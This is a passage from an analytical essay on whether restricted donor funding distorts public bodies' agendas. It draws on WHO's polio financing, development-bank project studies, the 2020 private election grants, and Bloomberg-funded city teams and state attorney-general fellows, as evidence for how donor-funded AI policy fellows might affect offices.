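It is harder to tell whether member states tried to rebalance. The vaccine figures suggest offsetting, since states contributed very little to a subject that donors funded heavily, but states still gave infectious disease as a whole 61% of the regular budget. The budget totals don't show why they gave it so much. States may have been content with the overall split, in which case the earmarks distorted nothing at this broad level, or they may have had too much money committed to existing staff and programmes to move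 it.

The Gates Foundation supplied 56.5% of WHO's money for polio eradication in 2022–23. It gave WHO $830 million in total over those two years, out of a budget of $6.7 billion, according to Undark's *The Gates Foundation's Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews* (2025). If the foundation put its usual 58% of that money toward polio, it gave about $480 million, which implies about $850 million for polio from all donors, or 13% of WHO's budget. By this rough estimate, the earmarks distorted WHO's spending on polio only if WHO would otherwise have spent less than about 13% of its budget on the disease.

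### The argument over polio

One argument that WHO would have chosen polio anyway is that its commitment to eradication predates the foundation. The World Health Assembly, in which all member states vote, resolved in 1988 to eradicate the disease. *Intensified Local Resource Mobilization for the Polio Eradication Initiative* (Yehualashet, Horton and colleagues, 2016), which several WHO employees co-wrote, reports that cases had fallen by 99% by 2000. It also cites an estimate that eradication would bring net benefits of $40 billion to $50 billion between 1988 and 2035. In 2012 the assembly declared the completion of eradication an emergency for global public health.

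Governments also paid heavily for polio eradication. *The Public Health Legacy of Polio Eradication in Africa* lists the money that donors had confirmed by April 2016, three years after a fundraising summit. The Gates Foundation had confirmed $1,108 million, and Britain, the United States and Norway together had confirmed about $1,094 million. These governments could have spent the money on other diseases, and no foundation had earmarked their budgets.

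Comparing spending with disease burden is also unfair to polio. Few people catch it now because governments and donors spent billions to stop it. A campaign to eradicate a disease will look most wasteful just before it succeeds, when it still costs a great deal and almost nobody is ill. But this defence holds only if the campaign succeeds, which some experts have long doubted. Donald Henderson, a pioneer of smallpox eradication, said that polio eradication had become "more of a 'movement'" than an initiative open to objective judgment, according to the news digest *Agencies*. He favoured cheaper, sustained control through regular vaccination.

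Marlee Tichenor, a medical anthropologist at the University of Edinburgh, similarly told Undark in 2025 that disease control sends resources to the places that need them most, whereas eradication requires ever more money and labour to pursue the last cases. The original target for eradicating polio was 2000, but the disease was still endemic in Pakistan and Afghanistan a quarter of a century later.

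The 1988 vote is good evidence that the foundation did not put polio on WHO's agenda, but much weaker evidence of how much money would have gone to polio, or how long WHO would have persisted, without the foundation. With unconditional funds, WHO might have accepted in 2010 that it had missed its target and moved some of the money to routine vaccination. Instead, the campaign came to depend more heavily on the foundation. *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems' resilience* puts the foundation's share of the wider international polio initiative's budget at around 35% in 2020.

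In 2017 the member states in the assembly noted "with great concern" how much WHO relied on funding from the polio initiative, and asked the director-general for a plan to protect WHO's key assets as the money declined. They still wanted to eradicate polio, but they had let a temporary programme pay for things WHO would need permanently.

When CIDRAP asked WHO about the study by Kennedy and Thakrar, WHO replied that the partnership had also focused on health systems, and that capacity built for one area of health can benefit others. The point is fair, although WHO has an obvious interest in keeping its donor happy. A grant for polio surveillance may pay for a laboratory that later detects measles, but a researcher who codes grants by their stated purpose will count the whole grant as polio spending. The foundation's money therefore probably helped health systems more than the 0.7% figure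 indicates.

The foundation replied that governments have the primary responsibility for funding and leading WHO. A spokesperson told CIDRAP that philanthropy can make "an important but limited contribution", and that the foundation hoped its share would become even smaller as governments paid more. Kennedy and Thakrar largely agree, and blame member states for failing over four decades to raise fees in line with WHO's needs. But raising fees would require many governments to agree, while the foundation could make its gifts less restrictive on its own. In an earlier version of their study, which covered 1998 to 2022, Kennedy and Thakrar classed every grant the foundation made to WHO as earmarked.

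### After the American withdrawal

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. American contributions had ranged from $163 million to $816 million a year over the previous decade. The loss of membership fees matters most for WHO's ability to offset earmarked funding, because fees are its most flexible income. The United States owed $219.3 million in fees for 2022–23, about 23% of the total, so WHO lost nearly a quarter of this income, although member states had already agreed to raise their fees in stages.

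WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It merged 76 headquarters departments into 34 and lost about a quarter of its staff (2,371 of the 9,401 it had at the start of 2025), according to 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. In September 2026, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that the organisation was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, the Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported in *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

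The Gates Foundation is now WHO's largest donor. WHO's budget portal for 2024–25 lists $763 million from the foundation, or about 13% of voluntary contributions, according to Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of private donors. The foundation had given more in 2022–23, $830 million, when it was not the largest donor. Whether it had ever led the list before depends on the accounts used. Undark called this the first time, but Clinton and Sridhar's figures for 2012 put the foundation ahead of the United States, by $271 million to $238 million.

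Gavi came second, with $645 million. The Gates Foundation is one of Gavi's founding supporters and provided a quarter of its money between 2000 and 2013. If that share still held, about $160 million of what Gavi gave WHO would have come from the foundation. Iwunna and colleagues left such indirect flows out of their dataset because tracing them would require a forensic analysis. The published totals therefore understate how much of WHO's money originally comes from the foundation.

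The foundation kept funding the WHO after the United States announced its exit from the organisation. The WHO received the largest share of the foundation's $4.5 billion in 2025 grants, according to Devex's *WHO's next leader might need to be a unicorn*. Polio remains a priority for the foundation, whose *Annual Report 2025* lists $749 million for it across all recipients.

A donor that gives the same amount each year has a larger effect when the organisation's budget shrinks. An earmarked gift worth 10% of the budget rises to 12.7% after a 21% cut, and WHO also has less money of its own to offset the gift's effect. Lawrence Gostin, a global health lawyer at Georgetown University, told Undark that private gifts usually go to specific projects such as polio eradication, so they will not help with shortfalls elsewhere.

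More flexible money would have to come mainly from other governments, and the signs in 2026 were mixed. China now pays the most in membership fees, but its voluntary giving remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years. Newtalk reported 17 months later that there was no public record of any payment, though China may have paid some of it.

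Germany is now the largest government contributor to WHO overall, and most of its support is not earmarked, as Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*. Germany's draft budget for 2027 would raise its WHO fees slightly, to €34.39 million, but cut the health ministry's main fund for international health by 15.3%, to €47.33 million. That fund pays for several programmes, including Germany's voluntary contributions to WHO, so part of the cut could fall on money that WHO is free to move between diseases.

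## Studies that compare funded with unfunded bodies

WHO's accounts show where the Gates Foundation's money went, but researchers have no comparable body that received the same sum without conditions. They have instead compared projects within development banks, asked UN staff about hypothetical grants, and matched American counties that took a private election grant with similar counties that did not. These methods give better evidence of cause and effect than budget tracing does, though most of the studies do not measure influence over an agenda.

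### Earmarked and core-funded projects

*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) is the largest comparison. It covers 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four smaller organisations approved between 1990 and 2020, and compares those with at least some earmarked money with those that had only core funding. Evaluators at each organisation had rated how well it designed and supervised its projects, and the researchers converted these ratings to a common scale from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 6 (very satisfactory).

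Earmarked projects scored 0.063 points lower on average, a small gap equivalent to one project in 16 losing a full point and the rest losing nothing. The estimate accounts for average differences between organisations, countries, sectors and years of approval. For World Bank projects, also adjusting for their size and whether they were pilots only reduced the gap from 0.073 to 0.066.

| Organisation | Projects | Rating of earmarked projects compared with core-funded ones | Clear of chance by the usual standard? |
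|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 6,246 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Asian Development Bank | 832 | −0.03 | No |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 251 | +0.20 | No |
| African Development Bank | 179 | −0.39 | Yes |
| Caribbean Development Bank | 14 | −0.18 | No |
| All five together | 7,571 | −0.06 | Yes |

The separate estimates use slightly fewer projects in total than the combined one, which mostly reflects the World Bank.

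Heinzel and colleagues blame the reporting burden. Donors who earmark money often want their own reports and evaluations, and staff who write them have less time for the projects. In line with this, the World Bank spent about 1.5 times as much on supervising earmarked projects as on comparable core-funded ones. The researchers did not observe how staff used their time, so this explanation is an inference, but other evidence makes it plausible. WHO alone prepared 2,301 interim and 699 final reports for individual donors in 2016, or about eight a day, according to a count cited in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2024).

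Another possible explanation is that donors earmark money for pet projects that would score badly however they were funded. To account for this, Heinzel and colleagues used the fact that donors prefer some of the World Bank's 17 loan types to others. They predicted whether a project had earmarked money from how common earmarking was among loans of the same type that year, and adjusted for how well that type usually performed. The estimated loss rose to 0.47 points, about seven times the simple estimate. But the same method implies that earmarked projects cost about 20 times as much to supervise, an estimate that is hard to believe and very imprecise. The simple comparison is probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

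Heinzel and colleagues found no reliable difference in evaluators' ratings of whether projects achieved their objectives. They also found no loss of performance when donors co-financed a project. Co-financing requires less administrative work than a trust fund, so this result supports their view that the losses come from the procedures attached to the money.

None of these ratings measures what the World Bank chose to work on, and the adjustment for sector hides much of any effect donors had on that choice. If donors had pushed the Bank from roads into health, the study would have compared its health projects with one another and missed the move. The researchers report that earmarked projects went more often to agriculture, health, education and water, but nobody knows where the Bank would have put the same money without conditions. The finding on supervision costs is more useful for understanding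 agenda setting, because supervision commits some of the Bank's own staff time, as a small matching requirement would.

Reinsberg and Siauwijaya studied whole organisations, using 64 assessments of 32 international bodies by the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network, which 22 member states run jointly. They separated process (planning, management, learning from results) from outcomes (whether the work was relevant, efficient and lasting). When a body's reliance on earmarked money was one standard deviation higher, its process score was more than a third of a standard deviation lower, but its outcome score was no different. The sample is small, with an average of two assessments per body, and the result was statistically weaker when they tried to separate cause from correlation.

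Performance may also affect funding. Reinsberg, Heinzel and Siauwijaya found in *Tracking earmarked funding to international organizations* (2024) that bodies with better outcomes attracted more earmarked money but not more core funding. If donors reward success with earmarks, a simple comparison could understate the harm that earmarks do to outcomes.

Evidence on core funding from the UN Development Programme is mixed. Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria (2025), in *Core funding and the performance of international organizations*, argue that its projects do worse on outputs, the things a project directly produces, when they have more core money. Yet Linnér and Reinsberg (2026), in *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*, find that core funding there is associated with gains in the Human Development Index, a combined measure of income, education and life expectancy, while earmarked funding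 is not. Donors who watch a project closely may therefore get more outputs but less of the outcome they ultimately wanted. Linnér and Reinsberg also conclude that earmarked funding generally produces poor outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of any such effect across the 32 organisations.

Most of this research comes from one team, whose University of Glasgow programme has £1.4 million from the UK's public research funder. The work is careful and the team has published much of its data, but the findings would be stronger if unconnected researchers had reached them too. The earmarked money studied also came largely from governments, so the findings are a good guide to foundations only if foundations ask for similar paperwork.

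### What UN staff prefer

Heinzel, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya also asked staff at six UN bodies about earmarking, in an experiment published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2026. Staff read randomly assigned descriptions of different earmarking arrangements, so differences in their answers should reflect the arrangements rather than who read about them. The study was a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone knows the results.

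In an experiment, UN staff clearly preferred earmarks that paid for their own area of work, according to a summary in PoliSciData's *UN Staff Prefer Earmarked Funds for Their Own Work*. However, the type of earmark made no difference to how much funding they thought appropriate for their organisation or to the overheads they expected it to charge. These amounts should have varied with the type of earmark if staff had been willing to give up freedom for a bigger budget, or had wanted compensation for the extra work. The experiment therefore provides no estimate of how much more funding would persuade UN staff to accept less discretion.

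These are opinions about hypothetical grants, but they are more relevant to agenda setting than the project ratings are. Suppose an AI office has one team working on biological weapons and another on automated lending, and its director would divide new money equally between them. If a donor offers money only for the work on biological weapons, that team will still welcome it. A manager's enthusiasm for a grant may therefore show only that the grant suits the manager's own unit. Evidence of the whole body's priorities has to come from someone who was responsible for all of it, or from plans it made before the offer.

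### The 2020 election grants

The best comparison of funded and unfunded government offices comes from American elections. In 2020 local election officials had to run a presidential election during a pandemic, with aid from Congress that many considered too small. That autumn Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and Priscilla Chan gave about $350 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a Chicago non-profit that passed the money on to election offices. APM Reports (2020) counted more than 2,500 jurisdictions that received grants and interviewed 25 election directors in swing states who called the money essential to preventing a meltdown.

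Critics saw the Center's grants as a way of helping Joe Biden. Walter (2024), the president of the Capital Research Center, a group that studies how special interests use non-profits, told a House committee that 90% of the grants in Wisconsin went to places Biden won, as did 86% in Michigan, 83% in Pennsylvania and 75% in Arizona. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the size of a grant depended partly on the number of eligible voters, and big cities mostly vote Democratic. The grants also could have helped Biden only if they changed who voted or how they voted.

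*Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?* (Lal and Thompson, 2024) examines grants from the Center for Tech and Civic Life to local election authorities. About 65% of counties where Hillary Clinton had won three-quarters of the two-party vote in 2016 received a grant, compared with about 30% of counties where Donald Trump had done equally well. The Center had invited every local election authority to apply and funded every eligible applicant, so the gap came from differences in who applied. Part of it reflected population and the attitude of state officials, some of whom encouraged applications while others threatened to sue. Counties where a Democrat ran elections were also 8 percentage points more likely to get a grant than otherwise similar counties.

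A direct comparison of funded and unfunded counties would mostly compare Democratic places with Republican ones. Lal and Thompson instead used synthetic control, which compares a funded county with a weighted average of unfunded ones, chosen to match its past results. Suppose that in past elections a funded county's turnout closely followed an average weighted 60% to county A and 40% to county B. If turnout in 2020 is 70% in A and 65% in B, the weighted average is 68%. If the funded county's turnout is 68.1%, the estimated effect of the grant is 0.1 percentage points. Lal and Thompson had election results going back to 1992, so they could check whether the weighted averages had matched the funded counties' results before the grants.

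Lal and Thompson estimated that a grant raised turnout by less than 0.14 percentage points, or fewer than 140 extra voters in a county with 100,000 adults. They also estimated that it raised the Democratic share of the vote by between 0.03 and 0.36 points, depending on the method. The upper figure could matter in a very close state, but when they subtracted the average effect from the 2020 results, Biden still won. They found similar effects in large counties and battleground states, and no sign that unusually large grants had much larger effects. The main analysis leaves out ten states where towns and cities run elections, though a separate study of Wisconsin's municipalities produced similar results.

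The small effect makes sense given how little the money could buy. The typical grant was 81 cents per adult, about a tenth of what a local government normally spends on an election. Lal and Thompson work through a deliberately extreme case in which a county sends all its new poll workers to one heavily Democratic polling place and cuts the wait there by ten minutes. Even then, the county's Democratic vote share rises by only about 0.02 percentage points.

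Not everyone accepts this conclusion. Gaines, Gimpel and Reeves (2026), in *Public Opinion on Private Funding of Public Elections*, describe a series of conflicting analyses after the election. They contrast Lal and Thompson's with a 2021 analysis by Doyle, from the side that claimed the grants had raised turnout in Democratic strongholds. Both sides agree that the money went disproportionately to Democratic areas but disagree about its effect there. A larger estimate would be convincing only if it accounted for the differences between counties that applied and those that did not.

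Election results are weak evidence of whether donors set an office's agenda. The law gives an election office its main task, and the grants could cover almost anything the office did to carry it out. In the offsetting model's terms, the office already wanted to spend nearly all its money on the donor's topic, so the condition could hardly distort its spending. The donors might still have affected how offices ran the election, for example by making postal voting easier. In Wisconsin, about 40% of the money went on staff and another 40% on equipment such as voting machines and drop boxes, but these figures do not show what the same offices would have bought with public money.

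The study is therefore mainly evidence about capacity. It shows that a modest increase in an office's budget can leave the final result almost unchanged, even when the recipients lean heavily to one side. This is somewhat reassuring about foundation money in general, but an AI fellow who joins a three-person office raises its capacity by a third, and that office has far more freedom than an election clerk to choose its work.

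### The state bans

By the end of 2021, more than two years before Lal and Thompson's study appeared, 11 states had banned or strictly limited private grants to election offices. By June 2026, 29 states had done so, according to Gaines and colleagues, most recently Wyoming. Most of the laws passed where Republicans controlled the whole state government. In Pennsylvania, a Democratic governor accepted a ban in a compromise that also increased public funding for elections, which at least addressed the shortage that had made the grants attractive.

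Voters have also backed restrictions on these donations. Louisiana voters passed a constitutional amendment with 73% of the vote in 2023, and Wisconsin voters passed one with 54% in 2024. But in 2022, Michigan voters approved an amendment that protects local governments' right to accept the donations. In an August 2024 national survey by Gaines and colleagues, 38% of respondents who had seen no arguments on either side wanted a ban, 15% wanted regulation, 2% would have allowed the donations without rules, and 45% said they did not know enough to answer.

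The Center for Tech and Civic Life ran another grant programme in 2024. According to Ballotpedia's *Center for Technology and Civic Life (CTCL)*, by then the Center acknowledged on its website that 28 states had laws banning or regulating such funding. The legislators behind those laws may have believed the early claims of partisan bias, or they may have objected to private money in election offices regardless of its effect. Better estimates of turnout would address only the concern about bias.

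The laws cover only election offices. In October 2025, the Defense Department accepted a $130 million private donation, later linked to Timothy Mellon, to help pay military salaries during a government shutdown.

### What a study of AI offices would need

There are too few AI policy offices for researchers to simply repeat any of these studies on them. Even with 7,571 projects from the World Bank and its peers, the estimated gap of 0.063 points had a standard error of 0.030, so it was barely statistically significant. If a researcher rated 20 comparable AI offices on the same scale, and the ratings varied as much as the projects' did, the standard error would be about 0.6, and the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than a full point.

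Many AI offices are also too new for synthetic control. Lal and Thompson could match counties on seven earlier presidential elections, but an office that opened with a donor-funded specialist on staff has no record from before the funding to match.

Another difficulty is that bodies don't receive support at random. The Center for Tech and Civic Life funded every eligible applicant, so Lal and Thompson only had to account for why some counties applied. When a fellow is placed in an office, the donor, the fellow and the office can all influence the match, so the selection effect is likely to be stronger.

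Congress is a more promising place to try, because it has hundreds of offices that do similar work and leave public records of their bills, letters and hearings. If 120 of them asked for help, a lottery could divide them into three groups of 40. Each office in the first group would get a fellow who may work only on AI, each office in the second would get an extra person who may work on anything, and offices in the third would get nobody. For the small office in the earlier example, the subsidy model predicts that the unrestricted person would add 100 hours of AI work a year and the fellow 2,000, so the restriction would account for 1,900 of the fellow's hours.

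If offices with a free choice also assigned their extra person to AI, the restriction would make little difference and the worry about capture would largely disappear. This middle group is therefore the important one, but existing studies don't include it. It is also the hardest to pay for, because a donor who cares about AI has little reason to fund work on farm policy. A government or a university would probably have to fund it.

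If fellows are not assigned by lottery, researchers could compare the bodies that received one with applicants that narrowly missed out. This would show what the fellow added, but not how much of it came from the restriction to AI.

In any design, the records would have to cover every subject an office handles, because a study that counted only AI work would miss whatever the staff dropped. The people who sort documents by subject should not know which offices had fellows. Offices also affect one another. A fellow who drafts a bill will look for co-sponsors, and staff in offices without a fellow will then spend time on it. A comparison between offices would therefore understate the fellow's effect. It might be better to assign fellows by committee and compare the agendas of whole committees, though Congress has far fewer committees than offices.

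## Bloomberg money in city halls and state law offices

Without such a lottery, the nearest substitute is to compare restricted and unrestricted gifts from the same donor. Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York, has made both kinds through Bloomberg Philanthropies, which has paid for city staff who work on whatever their mayor chooses and for state lawyers who work on energy, climate and the environment. If restrictions change a public body's agenda, the agenda should have changed more in the law offices than in the city halls.

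### A method for mayors

In 2011 Bloomberg Philanthropies announced $24 million over three years for "innovation delivery teams" in Atlanta, Chicago, Louisville, Memphis and New Orleans. That averages $1.6 million a year per city. According to the terms reposted by Olbios, the donor would pay the teams' salaries and City Hall would identify the problems. *12 Cities Awarded 'Innovation Delivery Team' Grants from Bloomberg Philanthropies* (Brasuell, 2014) reported a $45 million expansion to 12 American cities and two abroad.

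The 2014 grants let mayors hire a team for up to three years. Bloomberg Philanthropies described the teams as in-house consultants "moving from one mayoral priority to the next". Government Technology gave affordable housing, public safety and customer service as examples of their work, and a later group of seven cities added poverty and neighbourhood renewal. Bloomberg Philanthropies has supported 115 teams.

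The donor kept control of how the teams worked. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *14 Cities Awarded Innovation Grants by the Bloomberg Foundation*, the teams were to assess a problem with data, design a response, find partners and measure the results, following a model that drew on research by Bloomberg Philanthropies and Nesta, a British research organisation. A mayor could choose the problem, such as homelessness or potholes, but could not spend the grant on social workers or road crews. The method may also favour some problems over others, since a team that must show measurable results within three years has a reason to work on permit delays rather than racial segregation.

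In the Mayors Challenge, a Bloomberg competition for city governments, cities propose their own ideas and the donor picks the winners, so cities have some reason to guess what the judges will like.

What Works Cities coaches cities in using data. Bloomberg Philanthropies launched it in 2015 with $42 million for 100 mid-sized American cities, and What Works Cities (2018) announced that it had reached the hundredth in January 2018. Those cities had combined budgets of more than $104 billion, so the programme cost about 0.04% of that total. A gift that small could hardly redirect a city's spending by its size alone, so it would have to work by changing how officials make decisions.

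Bloomberg's help with AI has grown out of the same work. In 2022 Bloomberg Philanthropies and Johns Hopkins University started the City Data Alliance, which Bloomberg Philanthropies says has since helped 80 cities in 12 countries. The support now includes testing AI in city services and expanding the uses that succeed. Bloomberg is helping cities use AI, whereas most of the funders in Washington pay for people who write policy about it. This help could still affect policy, because a city that has spent a year learning to use AI may become less interested in restricting it.

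### What the city evidence can show

Bloomberg Philanthropies reports training 557 mayors and 3,653 senior officials. These figures measure the size of its programmes, not their effect on what cities work on. The count of 115 innovation teams includes every team since 2011, whether or not the city kept it when the grant ended.

The foundation also funds "rigorous, independent evaluations" of promising ideas that cities have already put into practice, according to Bloomberg Cities Idea Exchange's *The Evidence*. The evaluators ask whether, how and why an idea works, but not whether the city would have pursued it without the grant.

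The variety of subjects is the best available evidence that mayors chose them. A donor quietly steering the teams would probably have produced more similar lists in different cities. This evidence is weak, because the published examples come mostly from the donor's own announcements and cities that disliked the method would not have applied. A better test would compare each mayor's published priorities before the grant with the team's projects afterwards.

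Donors sometimes choose the subject that cities work on. According to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organisations, Bloomberg Philanthropies joined the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group in November 2018 to help ten cities improve economic mobility, meaning people's chances of moving up from poverty. The funders ran the effort through What Works Cities. Results for America (2019), the non-profit that managed it, listed behavioural science specialists to support each city's pilot project and economists to analyse local data. Each city set its own goals for economic mobility.

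A donor that builds a network to teach a method can therefore use it later to promote a topic at little extra cost. By 2018 the donor already had working relationships with 100 city halls, whose staff were used to its advisers. A mayor who had never ranked economic mobility first could easily accept the offer.

### Lawyers for a named cause

Each American state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can sue companies and the federal government on the state's behalf. In August 2017, New York University's law school opened the State Energy & Environmental Impact Center to help attorneys general fight the Trump administration's environmental rollbacks. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $6 million. Inside Philanthropy's *Bloomberg’s Latest Tool in the Trump Fight* called the grant a more explicit shot at the administration than Bloomberg's $200 million programme for mayors.

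The centre planned to place ten lawyers in state offices as special assistant attorneys general for two years, the length of Bloomberg's promised funding. NYU Law announced that a member of Bloomberg Philanthropies' environment staff sat on the centre's advisory council.

Under its *Employee Secondment Agreement* (2019), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office recruited and chose the lawyer, who remained an employee of the centre. The university paid the lawyer's salary and benefits. The lawyer worked under the office's direction, owed it a duty of loyalty and followed its rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Either side could end the arrangement on seven days' notice.

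Under the agreement, the lawyer would work "primarily" on clean energy, climate change and environmental matters of regional or national importance, a looser restriction than critics sometimes suggest. Another clause disclaimed any intention to induce the office to take or avoid any action, and left the office sole discretion over its cases, including environmental ones. The centre could not obtain confidential work without the office's permission. The agreement also barred the lawyer from lobbying, election work and any matter that involved the university.

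Under these terms, the donor chose the field and the attorney general controlled each case within it. The field could be broad. *Special Assistant Attorney General* (2024), a job notice from the New York State Attorney General, describes past fellows' work on lead paint and pollution from truck traffic as well as climate change. The post paid between $101,409 and $173,265 for a one-year term, with a possible second year.

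The State Impact Center chose offices that already agreed with it. When it announced the first seven, its director, David Hayes, said that each had "demonstrated a commitment to advancing progressive policies" on energy and the environment (State Impact Center, 2017). In an article reproduced by Stanford Law School, Hayes told an interviewer that Republicans would be welcome, although the centre would support "progressive positions". Eight years later, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote that no fellow was known to have worked in a Republican attorney general's office.

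This arrangement closely fits Hall and Deardorff's concept of legislative subsidy. It also produces a strong selection effect, because the chosen offices were committed to the cause before any fellow arrived.

### Would the offices have done the work anyway?

Both critics and supporters of the programme have made claims about what would have happened without the money. *Law Enforcement for Rent* (Horner 2018), which drew on public records obtained over two and a half years, reported that every participating office had to promise that the work would not get done without private funding. Horner wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes most climate regulation and had received a subpoena, later withdrawn, in an earlier investigation by attorneys general. The promise is still important because a donor who demands it is trying to prevent its money from replacing public spending.

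An applicant had a strong incentive to make the promise whether or not it was true. Horner's own records suggest that New York had started working on climate change well before the money arrived. Its attorney general issued a first subpoena over climate change in November 2015 and recruited a coalition of other states in March 2016. When the office applied for fellows in 2017, it cited the strain on its staff and said it needed more lawyers to help build cases for compensation. It received two fellows. The donor did not put climate change on the office's agenda, though the fellows may have let New York bring more cases or bring them sooner.

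The dairy groups that sued Wisconsin's attorney general over the programme in 2025 argued almost the reverse of Horner's point. They described offsetting in Wisconsin Dairy Alliance's *Complaint* (2025), saying that the fellow freed other lawyers to pursue the groups' members and that the extra help made it easier for the state to join lawsuits on subjects as remote as birthright citizenship.

A large law office could fairly easily offset a donor's restriction by reassigning its own lawyers. Suppose an office has 200 lawyers and wants 4% of them, or eight, on environmental work. If a donor adds one lawyer who can do only environmental work, the office needs 8.04 environmental lawyers to keep the same split, so it can move almost one of its own eight to consumer fraud. The restriction would change the split only if those eight were too specialised to move, or if the office kept its promise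 that the donor-funded work would add to its existing environmental work.

Minnesota offers some evidence of what an attorney general would have done with unrestricted help. In 2022 Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, asked the legislature for seven more lawyers to handle complex cases, but not specifically environmental ones (Clark, 2022, *State AGs rebuked for 'soliciting billionaires' in climate cases*). He probably would have assigned some of them to climate work and the rest elsewhere, whereas the fellowship assigned its lawyers mainly to environmental work.

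Ellison's office signed its agreement with the university in May 2019 and sued Exxon Mobil, Koch Industries and the American Petroleum Institute in 2020 for misleading the public about climate change. Opponents believed the agreement led to the lawsuit, but dozens of state and local governments had brought similar suits. Although a fellow gives an office the means to bring such a case, some states that took fellows never did. Washington State hired one, yet emails that Horner obtained show its lawyers had doubts in 2019 about the science that links particular disasters to climate change.

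National politics seems to have affected the number of multistate environmental cases far more than the fellows did. Breggin (2025), using the centre's own database, counted 18 such cases in the early months of Trump's second term, compared with two at the same point in Joe Biden's presidency. The fellowship existed in both periods, so it can't explain the jump, though it may have helped some states respond faster. Multistate cases also make the fellows' effect harder to isolate, because a brief a fellow writes in New York can serve a dozen other offices.

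Wisconsin may provide a small natural test of whether a fellow adds to the work a state law office does. Its first fellow resigned in October 2022 and the second did not start until January 2024. If the state's environmental caseload fell during the gap and recovered afterwards, the fellow was probably adding work, but if it stayed level, the office's own staff were probably covering the same work. One lawyer's effect would be hard to separate from ordinary variation, though the dates are exact and the court records are public.

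### Challenges to the programme

Opponents have objected more to who pays the salary than to the quality of the work. In Oregon, a lawyer for the legislature concluded in September 2018 that the appointment of Steve Novick, a former Portland city commissioner, conflicted with state law because the university paid him and he reported partly to its programme. The state's deputy attorney general replied that the legislature's lawyer had read the wrong section, according to Willamette Week's *Legislative Counsel Says Steve Novick’s New Gig at Oregon Department of Justice* (2018). Oregon had long used privately paid special assistants for tobacco enforcement, bond issues and complicated health care deals.

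Virginia went further after its attorney general, Mark Herring, applied for fellows. In February 2019 the Republican legislature added a clause to the state budget to stop the arrangement, and The Washington Times (2019) called Virginia the first state to crack down. The clause requires government employees to do the office's legal work and limits their pay to money the legislature has appropriated. It has lasted through changes of party control, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2026) keeps it for the two years to mid-2028. The current version exempts law students and recent graduates on a stipend from their law school, but this exception would not cover the experienced litigators whom the New York programme recruits.

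A similar Minnesota bill died in May 2022. Ellison argued that it would also have stopped the office from using unpaid volunteer lawyers and the outside firms it needs for large cases. He told legislators that the fellows worked solely at the attorney general's direction and had helped win a settlement over lead poisoning. He also said that who paid them was irrelevant. Bethany Davis Noll, the centre's director, said that the host offices alone identified, directed and managed the work.

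This defence answers the charge that the donor ran the cases, but not the charge that the donor decided which part of the office would grow. Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University who studies attorneys general, told Clark that legislatures often understaff these offices. But Nolette was concerned about the fellowship even if it was legal, and feared that attorneys general were coming to serve their ideological allies more than the public.

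The Wisconsin case could produce the clearest legal answer. The plaintiffs are a former state justice department official and two dairy groups whose members the state has sued over pollution. They argue that no statute allows privately paid state attorneys, that the legislature's finance committee never approved the gift, and that the office ignored civil service rules. They also object to the agreement's list of subjects for these attorneys, since other state lawyers take their assignments from the elected attorney general.

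In August 2025 Judge Carey Reed found that the groups had standing and refused to dismiss their suit, according to *Wisconsin lawsuit over AG’s use of outside environmental lawyer advances* (Clark, 2025). The judge did not decide whether the agreement was lawful, and the Climate Litigation Database lists no later ruling in *Wisconsin Dairy Alliance, Inc. v. Kaul*. Attorney General Josh Kaul defended the department's record on clean water.

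### When the donor leaves

Bloomberg's first commitment to the state lawyers was for two years, but the programme was still recruiting in late 2024. The Rockefeller Foundation's 100 Resilient Cities shows what can happen when a donor stops paying. Rockefeller started the programme in 2013 to help cities withstand sudden shocks such as storms and slower strains such as poverty. It paid each city to hire a chief resilience officer to write and oversee a strategy. By 2018 cities had hired 83 officers and released 49 strategies, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Rockefeller Officially Shutters Its 100 Resilient Cities Program*, which put the foundation's investment at $164 million.

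On 1 April 2019 Rockefeller announced that it would end its funding for 100 Resilient Cities and dismiss the programme's staff. Ten days later, Chadwick (2019), in *100 Resilient Cities workers seek future beyond Rockefeller*, reported that more than 50 people involved in the programme were writing to the foundation's president, Rajiv Shah, to plead for money while they looked for new backers. The programme closed on 31 July. Rockefeller promised $8 million to keep the network of officers going, about 5% of what it had already spent on the programme.

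The foundation's priorities had changed. Planetizen's *More Detail on What Happened to 100 Resilient Cities* (2019) attributes the programme's closure partly to cost and the difficulty of measuring short-term results, and partly to Shah's preference for measurable outcomes in fields such as global health. Route Fifty's *The Rise, Fall, and Possible Rebirth of 100 Resilient Cities* (2019) reported that emails between programme staff in February 2019 had described pressure from the foundation to find "marketable evidence" of success.

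The evidence on what survived comes mainly from the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. It followed a sample of the cities to see whether their institutions changed and whether the changes lasted. Rockefeller paid for the work, as the institute's *Institutionalizing Urban Resilience* discloses, and had planned for it to continue through 2022, three years after the programme closed.

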